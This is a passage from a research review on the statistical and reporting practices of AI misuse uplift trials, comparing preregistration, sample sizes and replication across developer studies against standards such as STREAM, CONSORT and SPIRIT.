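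*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* restores the statistical category. It also repeats a warning from psychologists that their reform movement concentrated on statistics and neglected the other three categories. Uplift researchers may be making the opposite mistake by neglecting statistics.

### The public misuse trials

The table shows which remedies the public misuse trials used. The entries come from published descriptions of the trials, not from a search of the registries, so "none known" does not necessarily mean "no".

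| Trial | Publicly preregistered | Criteria set in advance | Registered report | Sites | Data available | Independently repeated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAND, 2024 | None known | None known | None known | One team | None known | None known |
| OpenAI, 2024 | None known | Unclear | None known | One team | Yes | None known |
| Meta, 2024 | None known | None known | None known | One team | None known | None known |
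| Anthropic, 2025 and 2026 | None known | Yes, in 2026 | None known | One team | None known | None known; Anthropic tested one model twice |
| Romero-Severson and colleagues, 2025 | None known | None known | None known | One laboratory | Individual results in the paper | None known |
| Zhang and colleagues, 2026 | None known | None known | None known | One team | None known | None known |
| Active Site, 2026 | Yes, on AsPredicted | Yes, in the registered plan | None known | One laboratory | Used by RAND and SecureBio; public release not known | None known |
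| Amazon, 2026 | None known | Three-part rule | None known | One team | None known | None known |

One of the eight organisations or teams publicly preregistered a trial, which is about the rate in prominent psychology journals. But eight is too few for a comparison, since the 95% interval runs from below 1% to above 50%. The lack of replication matters more. No outside team is known to have repeated any of these trials (last column), so misuse research has no replication rate.

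Criteria set in advance but kept private offer only some of the benefits of public registration. Anthropic decided before its 2026 trial how few critical errors would count as notable, and Amazon applied a strict rule for declaring an uplift. Setting such rules in advance can stop a developer from reinterpreting a result to suit itself, and it forces the developer to decide what would be worrying. But outsiders can't verify when a private rule was set. OpenAI treated a score of 8 out of 10 as a level of concern, for example, and readers can't tell from the published result whether it chose that level before or after seeing the scores. Outsiders also don't learn from a private rule that a trial has begun, so the developer can drop the trial without anyone noticing.

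### What the reporting standards ask for

Medicine has had detailed standards for planning and reporting trials for decades. CONSORT is a checklist for reporting a finished clinical trial, and SPIRIT is a checklist for the trial's plan. Both have extensions for trials of medical AI, which add items such as the version of the algorithm. Most of the items would also apply to a study in which healthy volunteers use a chatbot to plan an attack, though neither checklist was written for that kind of study.

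AI researchers have begun to write their own reporting standards. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) worked with 23 experts from government, companies, universities and civil society on *STREAM (ChemBio)*, a proposed standard for the model reports in which developers describe their tests. Its main checklist covers question-and-answer tests of chemical and biological knowledge, and an appendix offers preliminary guidance on uplift studies. The 2026 guidelines for randomized trials directly address uplift research.

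| Standard | Covers | On registration | On sample size |
|---|---|---|---|
| STREAM | Benchmark results in model reports | Say what would have falsified the conclusion, and whether this was preregistered | Give the number of test items and runs, and describe any human comparison group |
| 2026 guidelines | Randomized trials of AI's effect on people | Register beforehand, publish the protocol and analysis plan, report every departure | Calculate power at a p-value threshold of 0.005, assuming d of 0.3 to 0.4 if nothing better is known |
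| CONSORT | Reports of clinical trials | Give the registry and number | Explain how the researchers chose it |
| SPIRIT | Plans for clinical trials | Give the registry and number | Give the planned number and the reasoning |

STREAM asks for disclosure, so a developer could satisfy it by admitting that it had registered nothing and tested very few people. That admission would still let readers discount the result. The 2026 guidelines are much stricter. Under their significance threshold and assumed effects, a two-arm trial would need about 330 to 590 participants for 80% power, three to five times the median in the interviews. They suggest roughly four times as many participants to test whether AI helps one group more than another. Active Site's study, with 153 participants, would have about 37% power to detect d = 0.4 at the same threshold.

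Few misuse trials could recruit on that scale, and they could not publish a full protocol without revealing their tasks. STREAM handles secrecy better by letting developers leave dangerous details out of the public report if they show them to an independent party, such as a government AI institute, and print that party's statement. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* calls its guidelines a starting point, and they have not yet gone through pilot testing or wide review. A sensible compromise for misuse trials would combine the guidelines' demand for preregistration with STREAM's treatment of sensitive details, and let each team justify its sample size by the smallest effect of concern.

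McCaslin and colleagues designed STREAM so that outsiders could also use it to score model reports, and they illustrate the scoring with a stylised example. They say existing reports frequently omit basic details of method. One of their examples is Anthropic's 2025 trial of help with acquiring a biological weapon, which they consider potentially valuable but hard for outsiders to scrutinise. An interviewee told Paskov and colleagues that readers of model reports often cannot tell whether participants had a day or a week, or whether they sat a multiple-choice exam or carried out a long planning exercise. A result listed only as "not significant", as Meta's is in Vaccaro's table, would fail STREAM's standards for performance figures and uncertainty.

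### Why so few studies use the remedies

Secrecy is the reason most specific to misuse research. It explains why developers withhold tasks and transcripts, and partly explains why some trials are never published. It does not explain missing preregistrations well, since Active Site publicly registered a trial about producing a virus. CHI papers are also preregistered about as rarely as psychology articles, even though most of them contain no dangerous information.

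McCaslin and colleagues point out that developers write model reports on tight commercial schedules, often with several teams working under pressure. These schedules help explain the lack of registered reports and joint trials, but not the lack of ordinary preregistration, which adds little delay, especially for a developer that has already chosen its criteria.

Cost is the main obstacle to larger samples, more sites and independent repeats. One interviewee studied AI in legal work and recruited law students because practising lawyers were too expensive. Another explained that when a reviewer asks the team to test a second model, it has to recruit a new group of people, whereas it could simply rerun a benchmark. Outside teams also have little reason to spend money repeating a trial of a model that its developer has already replaced.

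Some researchers do not know the remedies well. *Embracing Transparency* (2024) reports interviews with 18 early-career researchers in human-computer interaction. One vaguely thought that preregistration meant having someone approve the method before data collection, which is closer to a registered report. Another believed that researchers could not change their method at all once they had registered it. A third had preregistered a study only because her collaborators, who were psychologists, asked her to. This fits the pattern among AI studies, where Salvi's and Hackenburg's teams preregistered their persuasion experiments, which borrow their methods from social science. Only half of the teams behind the 16 uplift studies in the interviews included a social scientist.

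Preregistrations are probably missing mainly because nothing requires them. Since 2005 leading medical journals have refused to publish a clinical trial unless the researchers registered it before enrolling the first patient. That may be why the only preregistrations that Hardwicke's team could open from 2014 to 2017 were on medical registries. Researchers in human-computer interaction face no such pressure. Ballou, Warriar and Deterding (2021), in *Are You Open?*, scored the field's journals on their openness policies, and the most common score was 0 out of 29. Salehzadeh Niksirat and colleagues reported that none of the field's journals offered registered reports as of January 2023. CHI's instructions, which Collins quotes, encourage authors to supply supporting materials but say this is optional.

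Requirements seem to change behaviour. Hardwicke and colleagues note that the few psychology journals that require data sharing appear to have done so successfully. But journals can't impose rules on a developer that publishes its results in its own system card, so stricter rules at CHI or in psychology would not affect most of the trials in the table.
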